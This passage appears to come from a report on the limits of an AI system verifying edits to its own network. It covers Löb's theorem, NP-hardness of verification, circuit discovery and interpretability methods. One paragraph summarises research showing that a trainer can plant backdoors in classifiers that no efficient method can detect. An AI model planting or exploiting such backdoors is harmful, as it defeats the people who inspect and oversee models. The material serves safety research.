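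Their proof shows that a system's detailed beliefs about itself can be consistent, but it does not give a practical way to form them. No program can compute a reflective oracle outright. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answers, but there is no way to check when a guess is close enough. Wyeth and colleagues also note that the argument that Self-AIXI learns to act optimally relies on a technical condition that has not been proved for any class of strategies.

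Hibbard's agent uses an approximate, non-circular model of itself and needs no oracle. The model estimates the value of possible next actions from a record of past actions and their results. Hibbard compares this to predicting the strength of an improved chess program before anyone builds it, using the known relation between a program's rating and how many moves ahead it searches. Such a model will make mistakes, and it may be badly wrong about an action that has no precedent in the record. The diagonal argument rules out only predictors that are never wrong, so it does not rule out this kind of model.

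### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

Some proposed designs for self-improving AI require certainty. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber described in 2009, rewrites its own program only after finding a proof that the new version will earn more reward. Such a machine needs a way to judge successors that will also act on proofs.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem. It calls an agent "tiling" if the agent would approve the construction of very similar agents, which would approve further ones in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In the simplest case, an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some proof system T, that the action achieves its goal. Suppose the agent considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. It cannot check the successor's future proofs one by one, because the successor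 is useful for finding proofs that the agent has not found. The agent therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever T proves is true.

Löb's theorem rules out this guarantee. Let T be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let X be any statement. The theorem states that if T proves "if X is provable in T, then X is true", then T already proves X. The proof uses a statement L that refers to itself in much the same way as a self-printing program does: "If L is provable in T, then X is true."

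1. Suppose T proves L. T can verify the proof, so it also proves that L is provable. Together with L, this yields X. Since T can reproduce this reasoning, it proves: "If L is provable, then X is provable."
2. By assumption, T proves: "If X is provable, then X is true."
3. Combining the two, T proves: "If L is provable, then X is true." But this is L itself, so T has now proved L.
4. Since L is provable, T can verify that too, and X follows.

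Suppose T proved that everything provable in T is true. Then T would prove that if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove the false statement 0 = 1. A consistent agent therefore cannot prove, in general, that a successor using the same proof system will reach only true conclusions. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. If its own system is T plus the assumption that T is reliable, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can approve only agents with a system weaker than T, so each generation must give up part of its logic, as Hibbard explains. An agent that started with a hundred such assumptions would run out after a hundred generations.

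Hibbard himself does not think the obstacle applies to real agents. Löb's and Gödel's theorems concern systems that can reason about infinitely many numbers, whereas an agent and its surroundings have only finitely many states. When there are finitely many cases, one can replace "for every x" with a list of them all. He gives the example of an arithmetic with only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, in which 1 + 2 = 0. One can check that every number has a partner that brings the sum to 0 by looking at a table of nine sums. Such a theory is consistent and settles every statement it can express.

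He concedes that the lists would usually be far too long, so an agent would have to search for shorter proofs and might not find them. Short proofs about large programs often use general arithmetic, which avoids listing the cases. An agent that relied on such arithmetic and tried to justify all of it within its own proof system would again face the limit set by Löb's theorem. It could accept its arithmetic without proof, as human mathematicians do, but then it would no longer be acting on proof alone.

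Hibbard also replies that proofs about the world were never certain, because they depend on assumptions about how likely observations are and on the reliability of the agent's memory. He adds that AI has succeeded by learning from statistics, not by logical deduction. An agent that accepts a successor because it is very probably reliable does not need the guarantee that Löb's theorem rules out. But it needs good estimates, because small risks add up. If each of a thousand successive changes has a 99.9 per cent chance of being harmless, independently of the others, the chance that they are all harmless is about 37 per cent.

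Later research on tiling has moved towards probabilities. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), a project description, Abram Demski asks when agents will preserve desirable properties as they modify themselves. He identifies self-trust as the bottleneck in avoiding harmful self-modifications. With Hsia and Rapoport, he proved that a certain kind of agent that maximises expected value will see no advantage in modifying itself. The theorem assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real system comes close to doing.

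*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026), a research note, examines what happens if an agent is sometimes wrong about which action its future self will find best. If the agent's expectations are off by at most some amount, a self-modification can look better than no change by at most that same amount. For the error to disappear in the long run, it must shrink towards zero for all possible self-modifications together as the agent learns. The note does not show that any agent can achieve this.

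Demski now studies trust between reasoners with limited resources, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. He uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. He models human scientific progress as one such reasoner and AI progress as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

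### Whether incompleteness limits weight edits

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that any consistent proof system that includes arithmetic, and whose proofs a program can check, leaves some true statements unproved. Several authors have drawn conclusions from it about intelligent systems in general. Brcic and Yampolskiy discuss a result by Charlesworth that rules out self-comprehension, where comprehending a program means being able to produce correct proofs about whether programs halt. A system could fail this standard and still predict exactly how a particular weight edit will change its answers to a thousand test questions. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that theorems of this kind rule out 100 per cent guarantees but leave probabilistic ones attainable.

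Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines incompleteness with chaos theory. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small error ε in measuring the starting point grows at least as fast as Cεe^(λt) over time t, where C and λ are positive constants. A forecast with a tolerance of δ therefore fails after about (1/λ) × log(δ/(Cε)). Because of the logarithm, better measurement helps little; if errors double every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. Ganguly argues that an agent also cannot calculate, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead its own predictions will remain accurate.

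The argument is a sketch of a proof, and it concerns arbitrary environments, not particular networks. When a system runs an edited copy of itself, it has the exact weights and the exact input, so there is no measurement error to grow. A forward pass also has a fixed number of steps. Something like chaos could matter over a long task, because a rounding difference between two machines might change one token and cause the two texts to diverge. Ganguly suggests that the errors language models accumulate in long chains of reasoning may have a similar cause, but offers this as an illustration and gives no experimental evidence.

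In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) asks whether a system that can change everything about itself remains the same system. Perrier uses one operator, U, for updating the system and another, R, for describing it. Describing the system and then updating the description can give a different result from updating the system and then describing it (UR ≠ RU). Perrier shows that this normally happens when an update changes the distinctions the system uses to describe itself. If every part of the system can change, nothing fixed remains to identify the later system as the earlier one. Perrier compares this to the liar paradox ("This sentence is false").

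Perrier says that methods for editing the knowledge stored in networks do not go this far, because they leave some of the system's structure fixed. A system that edits its weights can also keep the old weight file, the test questions and the programs that compare the two versions outside the network it is changing. In that case, UR ≠ RU means that an old self-description may be wrong after an edit and that the system must make a new one.

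## Why guarantees about a network's behaviour on every input are hard to compute

A system that plans to edit itself can first edit a copy and test it on prompts of its choice, but it cannot test every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens, far more than any data centre could run.

An edit could therefore pass every test and still have a side effect that appears only with some rare phrase. To rule this out, the system would need a way to draw conclusions about all inputs without trying each one. This is possible for some networks, such as the six-weight loan network, which accepts infinitely many combinations of income and debt but follows one rule for all of them, "lend when income exceeds debt". Unlike the questions in Rice's theorem, questions about a single forward pass always have an answer that a computer could eventually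 find, but the difficulty is how long this takes.

### Verifying a network case by case

To verify a network, one specifies a set of inputs and a set of bad outputs, then checks whether any of the inputs leads to a bad output. For example, the bank might check whether the six-weight network ever refuses an applicant with an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 30.

Both neurons in this network are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output zero when their sum is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. We can therefore treat each neuron as a switch that is either on or off. Once we fix the switches, the score is an ordinary weighted sum of income and debt. Two switches have four settings:

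- With neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, the score is income minus debt. The bank refuses only if debt is at least as large as income, which is impossible for these applicants.
- With neuron 1 off and neuron 2 on, debt must be at least as large as income, which is again impossible.
- With both on or both off, income must equal debt, which is also impossible.

These few checks cover infinitely many applicants. Each check determines whether a list of linear inequalities has a common solution, and linear programming, a standard technique, does this quickly even for long lists. But the number of settings doubles with every additional neuron, so a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 settings, or about 2×10^90.

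The same method can compare two networks by checking whether their outputs can ever differ by more than some tolerance when both receive the same input. To check an edit for side effects, the method can compare the network before and after the edit on inputs that the edit should not affect.

### Why verification is NP-complete

A method that avoids this doubling for every network probably does not exist. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the question is whether a bad input exists, and the evidence can be a list of which neurons are on, which leaves the computer only one linear program to solve. A problem in NP is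 NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP.

To show that verification is this hard, one can turn a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether a logical formula such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)" can be true for some choice of true and false for its letters. The network for this formula works as follows:

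1. It has one input for each letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It calculates "not A" as 1 − A.
2. For each bracket, it adds up the three values in the bracket to get a sum s, and uses a ReLU to calculate 1 − max(0, 1 − s). The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if all are false.
3. It adds up the results for all the brackets.

This formula has two brackets, so the output is 2 exactly when the whole formula is true. Anyone who could quickly find out whether any input produces the output 2 could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

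Inputs to a network can also lie between 0 and 1, so the full proof needs extra ReLUs to exclude such values. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and fixed a mistake in this step. They also repaired the proof that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had used the bad input as the evidence, without showing that one can always write it down with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the ReLUs' on-off settings instead.

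The problem provably remains just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks in which every weight is zero, a fixed positive value or a fixed negative value. It becomes easy if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, but this doesn't help with large networks.

NP-completeness rules out a fast general method only if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time solution, as complexity theorists usually assume. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives a hardness result that does not need this assumption. It concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models, idealised so that they read texts of any length and each token draws on just one other token at a time. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems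 that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Such problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is equally hard. A system would face this second problem if it rewrote part of itself and had to check that its behaviour was unchanged.

Such guarantees are hard to compute because small transformers can count extremely high. A transformer whose size is polynomial in N can count to 2^(2^N), and the shortest text it accepts can be about that long. For N = 10, that length has 309 digits. Actual language models take inputs of limited length, so the proof does not apply to them directly.

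### Why finding circuits is hard

An explanation of its network might spare the system a search through inputs or settings, but finding that explanation can be just as hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how hard it is to find various kinds of circuit in plain layered networks, which also form part of every transformer. A "sufficient" circuit is a set of neurons that produces the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are switched off. The whole network is trivially sufficient, so researchers look for small circuits.

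The table lists their main results. "Fast" means that a polynomial-time method exists. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in NP, and "coNP" is the counterpart of NP for problems whose "no" answers have short evidence.

| What one wants to find | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | Harder than NP-complete, under standard assumptions |
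| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that, if given their activations from one input, makes the network treat other inputs like that one | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any few neurons from a chosen set | coNP-complete, but fast if the set is small | coNP-hard, but fast if the set and the number of input units are small |
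| Neurons that respond to one group of examples and not to another | Fast | Open |
| A sufficient circuit, of any size, with one neuron that it cannot do without | Fast | Open |

Finding a small circuit that matches a network's output on every input is harder than finding one that matches it on a single input, because even checking a proposed circuit is difficult. A computer can check a circuit on one input by running it and comparing its output with the network's. To check it on every input, the computer must show that no input makes the two outputs differ, which is itself a verification problem.

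Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard when the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights, and also when the circuit itself is small. It is still hard if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size, or if the method only has to be right with high probability. Counting the sufficient circuits is hard too, so one cannot easily tell whether they are common enough for a random search to find one.

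The last row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. A computer can find one by arranging the neurons in a line and switching them off from one end. The output is correct when no neurons are off and normally incorrect when all of them are, so at some point switching off one more neuron must break the output. By repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range, the computer can locate such a neuron among a million in about 20 tests. The circuit consists of this neuron and all those after it in the line, so it may include many that contribute nothing.

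Common automatic methods for finding circuits remove one component at a time and leave it out if the behaviour barely degrades. Adolfi and colleagues point out that these methods run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to find minimal circuits but are well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. This would explain why a circuit that works well in tests often fails on other inputs.

An explanation of how a language model adds can fit some inputs and not others. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gave a model with 2 billion weights problems that added two numbers of one to eight digits each. For each of the 64 combinations of lengths, Sun measured how much removing each of about 79,000 connections reduced performance. The combinations fell into about five groups that relied on the connections differently. For example, the model handled problems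 with a longer first number differently from problems with a longer second number, and its accuracy on the two sometimes differed by more than 20 per cent. Studying only numbers of equal length would therefore have given a misleading picture of how the model adds.

A network can also be made hard to check on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no efficient method can detect. The backdoor makes the classifier respond differently to specially altered inputs. For certain training methods, it stays undetectable even if someone looking for it has all the weights and the training data. Those methods are much simpler than the ones used to train language models, but the result shows that full access to a network's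 weights does not always reveal how it will behave. This could matter to an AI system if somebody else had trained its network.

### Worst case and typical case

These theorems describe the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every verification method is slow on some networks, but they do not identify which ones. The networks in the 3-SAT proof encode logical puzzles, and training may seldom produce similar ones.

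Katz and colleagues verified networks far faster than the worst case would suggest. They studied 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For 42 of these, they proved that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in a specified range of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The proofs took under eight hours in total and about 52,000 case splits, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 settings of even one network. Most of the reduction came from neurons that did not need a split. In the loan example, an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 30 already imply that neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, so only one of the four settings remains.

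Other properties were harder to check. One took more than four days of computing in total for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more. These networks were also tiny. After a single layer, Llama 3.1 405B's activations for one token contain more than fifty times as many numbers as each of these networks has ReLUs. Comparing two networks is harder still, because it doubles the number of ReLUs and the inputs usually range more widely. Proving that a network always responds similarly to similar inputs requires comparing two copies of it, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

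Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof much further. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. This task has about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The trained networks use a simple method. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one smaller, and then copy whatever they attend to.

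Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to write proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some percentage. Wherever a proof left part of the network unexplained, it had to assume that this part behaved in the most harmful way possible. They compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs, including these three:

| Method of proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
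| Use the fact that the network's output is a sum of separate paths | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use an explanation of what the paths do | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The method in the second row needs to check only certain simple lists, with at most three different numbers. Because of the way the paths combine, a network that is right on these lists must also be right on the more varied lists made from the same numbers. The third method is shorter still, but it ignores small details of the network and has to assume the worst case for them. Knowing more about the network improves the guarantee here too. When Gross and colleagues left out a step that relies on knowing which parts of the network barely vary, the guarantee fell to 35 per cent for about the same number of operations.

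The advantage of understanding the network grows with the size of the problem. Lists of 20 numbers instead of four would have about 10^36 possible inputs, too many to try. The second method's work grows only with the square of the list's length, so it would increase about 25-fold, provided that the longer-list network worked in the same way.

But the guarantees concern average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent still allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 17 million lists, so it cannot rule out a particular kind of error. The networks were also far simpler than language models, with a single layer and none of the ReLU neurons found in larger networks.

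A more serious obstacle to short proofs is that small errors multiply. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. In a network with Llama's 126 layers, overestimating the error by a factor of two at each layer would make the final estimate about 10^38 times too large. Errors in real networks usually don't combine so badly, but there may be no short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, much as Wu and colleagues do for random networks.

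### Circuits with guarantees

Two papers from 2026 prove narrower claims about networks closer to those in practical use. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) find circuits that provably agree with the whole network, within a set tolerance, on every input in small regions around chosen examples. To check a circuit, they join it to the network so that both receive the same input, and a verification program determines whether the two outputs can differ by more than the tolerance. They tested the method on small image-recognition networks. Circuits found in the usual way, by testing on samples, stopped agreeing with the network after even tiny changes to the images.

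Hadad and colleagues also examine what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. Suppose one part of a three-part circuit produces the right answer and the other two cancel each other out. Removing any single part breaks the circuit, so it looks minimal, but removing both of the cancelling parts leaves one part that still produces the right answer. Their procedure may need a number of checks proportional to the square of the number of parts to guarantee a circuit from which no single part can be removed. For a network with a thousand parts, that could mean a million verification problems, and the circuit might still not be the smallest.

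*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee against a different source of error, the choice of examples. Researchers usually search for a circuit using a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and replacing a few of them can produce a very different circuit. Anani and colleagues run the search many times on random parts of the set and keep only the components that it selects consistently. For example, if each run drops nine tenths of the examples and a component must appear with a probability above 90 per cent, then any component that meets this threshold will stay in the circuit after any four additions, removals or replacements of examples. The guarantee holds at a chosen level of statistical confidence.

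In tests on image networks and the language model GPT-2, these circuits were up to 56 per cent more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 80 per cent fewer components. They also worked better on unfamiliar kinds of image. The guarantee is only that choosing a few examples differently would not have changed the circuit, so the circuit may still behave differently from the network on some inputs.

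### What greater intelligence can change

A worst-case bound applies to every algorithm, including any that a superintelligent system runs. Faster hardware helps little, because a search through all on-off settings of the neurons needs about a thousand times as much computing power for every ten neurons added (2^10 is 1,024).

The system only needs a method that works for its own network, and NP-completeness does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. There may be a short proof that an edit is safe, and a more intelligent system would be more likely to find it. Gross and colleagues noticed how the parts of a network combine and used this to cut the work by a factor of four million, with a modestly weaker guarantee. A better researcher might notice regularities in language models that people have missed.

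Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes them easier to analyse, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because in many cases current methods find circuits that are unfaithful or needlessly large. These failures are evidence about the methods as well as the networks, so they don't settle what a much more capable researcher could find. The small networks that people have verified are also weak evidence about language models, which may lack the structure that made verification feasible.

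Greater intelligence would probably help more with finding failures than with ruling them out. If the system guesses a prompt that makes the edited network misbehave, it can confirm this by running the network once. If it finds no such prompt, one may still exist, and in the worst case even the shortest proof that none exists may be too long to write down. The system could still use statistical testing to estimate how often failures occur, but this would not guarantee the network's behaviour on every input.

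The system could also try to build a successor that is easier to check, in which most neurons stay either on or off across the inputs that matter. Verification is fast when few neurons can switch between the two states. The successor might be less capable, because a network whose neurons never switch can compute only weighted sums of its inputs.

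## How far a network's weights can be turned into a shorter explanation

Worst-case theorems do not settle whether a particular trained network has a short explanation. At least one small transformer has one. It adds two whole numbers modulo 113, so it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 100 and 50, it outputs 37.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained this network for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It has one layer, 512 neurons and about 226,000 weights. At first it memorised the training pairs and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too, so it had apparently learned a general method.

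### A network that adds on a circle

Adding modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then works as follows:

1. It looks up cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second. These are the coordinates of the two points on the circle.
2. Its attention and neurons combine these values to get, approximately, the coordinates of the sum:
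   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c from 0 to 112, its output weights calculate cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)). This is the score for c.
4. The c with the highest score is the network's answer.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. The angle w(a+b−c) is k(a+b−c)/113 turns. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, this is a whole number only if 113 divides a+b−c, so the correct remainder gets the highest score.

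With a single value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. If k is 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 and the angle is just short of a full turn. The network therefore uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, and removing everything else reduced its error by 70 per cent. They also found 433 neurons whose activations closely followed a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those activations with the formula's values raised the error by only 3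 per cent and did not change accuracy.

The rule "add the numbers and take the remainder" is much shorter and predicts the answers just as well. But the longer account can also predict the effect of an edit, such as deleting the weights for k = 14, and the short rule, like the loan network's, cannot.

This success does not automatically carry over, even to similar networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that some networks trained on the same task use a method called "pizza" instead of the "clock" method above, and that some run several methods in parallel. Two teams have also published plausible but contradictory explanations of the same small model, according to *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025).

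A network can also look complicated because researchers are using the wrong mathematics to describe it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a network trained to multiply modulo 113 turns multiplication into addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3^2 × 3^3 = 3^5 = 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. Such networks had seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition, but only a few frequencies remain when the numbers are arranged by exponent.

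### Why language models are harder

The addition network has plenty of room for five frequencies, but language models seem to represent many more features than they have neurons, a phenomenon researchers call superposition. In small test networks that Olah describes in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, two dimensions are enough to represent five features if each feature is rarely active.

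The five features point in directions 72 degrees apart. When one of them is active at strength 1, a reading along a neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, or 0.31, instead of 0. A later neuron can ignore readings that small. Two features that are active together can still cause errors, but if each is active independently one time in a thousand, a given pair coincides only one time in a million. Networks with thousands of dimensions can fit a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. This makes them harder for researchers to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Olah warns that unless researchers can untangle the features, a network may always turn out to have behaviours they did not know about.

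Computations are also spread out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that neurons, layers and attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) are not a network's natural parts. Single heads, like neurons, respond to several kinds of thing, and some representations seem to span several layers.

Backup components also make a network harder to explain. If two parts can do the same job, removing either one changes little, so a researcher who tests them separately may conclude that neither matters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found a mild form of this redundancy in a small language model, where two mechanisms with mostly overlapping roles help detect the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

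Finally, some of what a language model has learned may have no shorter description. The addition network could replace a table of 12,769 sums with one method because the sums follow a rule. Ten thousand unrelated ten-digit phone numbers follow no rule, and a model that can recite them must store about 330,000 bits. Most facts fall in between. The spelling of a town's name is partly predictable from its language, but the town's population is much harder to predict.

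### Sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs

A sparse dictionary is an attempt to undo superposition by giving each feature an entry of its own. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, built dictionaries for models with up to 70 billion weights. The largest has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, and the method works roughly like this:

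1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations.
2. Train a second, simpler network to turn each list of 8,192 activations into 65,536 feature values, and set all but the largest few dozen to zero.
3. Have the same network rebuild the original list by adding up one direction for each remaining feature, in proportion to its value. Training reduces the difference between the original list and the rebuilt one.
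4. Look at the texts on which each feature is active and give it a label, such as "French text" or "closing bracket".

According to Uddin and colleagues, such dictionaries typically leave 15 to 20 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained. A small error in the activations can make the output much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. The resulting model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after a tenth of its training.

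The description of a single token becomes much shorter. At 16 bits per number, 8,192 activations take up 131,072 bits. If 64 features are active, listing them takes 16 bits for each feature's position in the dictionary and 16 for its value, or 2,048 bits in total. But the reader also needs the dictionary. With 65,536 features at each of 80 layers, and 8,192 numbers to detect each feature and another 8,192 to write it back, the dictionaries contain about 86 billion numbers, more than the model itself.

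A larger dictionary may split a single feature into several narrower ones, so it is unclear how many features a dictionary should have. In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey choose the dictionary that gives the shortest total description. A larger dictionary needs fewer active features per token but more bits to specify each one. In several examples, the dictionary with the shortest description also had the more intuitive features.

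A dictionary lists the features a network represents but not how the network gets from one to the next. Attribution graphs are meant to show these steps for one input at a time. For each pair of features in successive layers, a program calculates how much a slight increase in the first would change the second, and multiplies this by the first feature's value. It draws an arrow where the result is large and discards features that contribute little to the output. Researchers then test the remaining graph by removing features from the model.

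Uddin and colleagues report that circuits of 49 to 347 features preserved 91 per cent of their models' accuracy on modular arithmetic. This is weak evidence that they understood the models, because their graphs leave out attention heads and they acknowledge using the same kind of removal test to find the circuits and to confirm them. They also doubt that anyone can interpret a circuit of several hundred features.

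Even an accurate attribution graph is not a full explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. An arrow shows how strongly one feature influenced another on one particular input, but not what would have happened if the first feature had had a different value.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations, which is more directly useful to a system that wants to edit them. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Their method represents each grid of weights as a sum of very simple pieces. A piece measures how far the incoming activations point in one particular direction, and adds a corresponding amount of another direction to the output. The procedure trains several things together:

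1. The pieces in each grid must add up to the original weights, apart from a remainder that training keeps small.
2. A second network estimates how much each piece matters for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down, so that as few pieces as possible count as needed.
3. The program removes the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, and measures how much the output changes. It tries random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones.
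4. Training adjusts the pieces to make this change as small as possible.

Without the damaging combinations, the method could produce a separate piece for every text in the training data, each of which happened to give the right output for that text. Together the pieces would match the model's behaviour perfectly on those texts, but they would just be a lookup table. They would not explain how the model works, and they would fail on new texts.

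The decomposition ended up using about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 mattered per token. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text when only some of the pieces were active. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| Active parts of the model | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
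|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every piece with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A model with an error of 2.71 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 6.7 per cent, compared with about 4.9 per cent at an error of 3.02. The gap is modest, but closing it took most of the training.

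The pieces that supposedly do not matter can still matter in combination. After a 20-step search for the most damaging way to remove them, the outputs differed from the original model's by 0.8 on a standard measure. After 320 steps, the difference was 40, and the outputs bore little relation to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect a good decomposition to withstand every such search, because a search can exploit random noise in circuits that play almost no part in normal use, but they do not know how much resistance is enough.

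A simple explanation can leave out a lot. Given the text "< u , v", for example, the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. A graph of only 14 pieces provides a readable explanation, in which attention carries information about the opening bracket forward and two later pieces raise the probability of a closing one. Those two pieces matter, since removing them from the full model lowers the probability to 0.046. But the 14 pieces fail completely when a search chooses how to remove the rest of the model. For the simpler text "< u", a graph that withstood such a search needed 162 pieces.

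As with dictionaries, the explanation is short only for a single token. Each piece contains 1,536 to 3,840 numbers, so the 205 pieces for a typical token contain at most about 800,000, or 3 per cent of the 28 million weights in the decomposed part of the model. All 10,000 pieces together contain 15 to 38 million numbers, about as many as the weights they replace. The decomposition also leaves out the tables that turn tokens into activations, which hold the model's other 39 million weights.

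### The limit from description length

A full explanation of a network may not be much shorter than the network itself. If an explanation lets a reader work out the network's exact output for every input, one could turn it into a program that computes those outputs. No exact explanation can therefore be shorter than the shortest such program, apart from a fixed allowance for the choice of language.

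For a random file, K would be close to the file's length. There are 2^n files of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) descriptions shorter than n − 10 bits, so at most one file in 1,024 can have a description that saves more than ten bits.

Trained weights are not random, and different weight files can compute the same thing. The 512 neurons of the addition network can be put in any order, along with their weights, without changing its answers, so about 3,900 bits of the file only record the order. Nobody knows K for a language model, and no general method can calculate it. K must be at least large enough to cover the unrelated facts that the model can reproduce.

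A short description is also not necessarily useful. The program that trained the addition network, together with its random starting values, probably fits in a few kilobytes if a standard generator produced those values from a single number. Running it again on the same hardware should reproduce all 226,000 weights. This description is short and exact, but using it requires repeating the training.

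The limit applies only to exact explanations. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) divide the description of a network into an explanation and the corrections needed to recover the network's true behaviour from it. They propose choosing how much error to allow, then looking for the simplest explanation that stays within that error. For the addition network, the five cosines need almost no corrections to predict which answer scores highest. Reproducing every score exactly would require corrections to 1.4 million numbers, several times as many as the network has weights.

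Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point in their philosophical account of the field, adopting the maxim that one can interpret a network only at a chosen scale of precision. What one can safely leave out depends on the question. A system trying to improve its arithmetic can probably ignore how it stores the populations of towns, but to rule out a rare side effect it has to be more careful, because the detail that an approximate account omits may be the cause.

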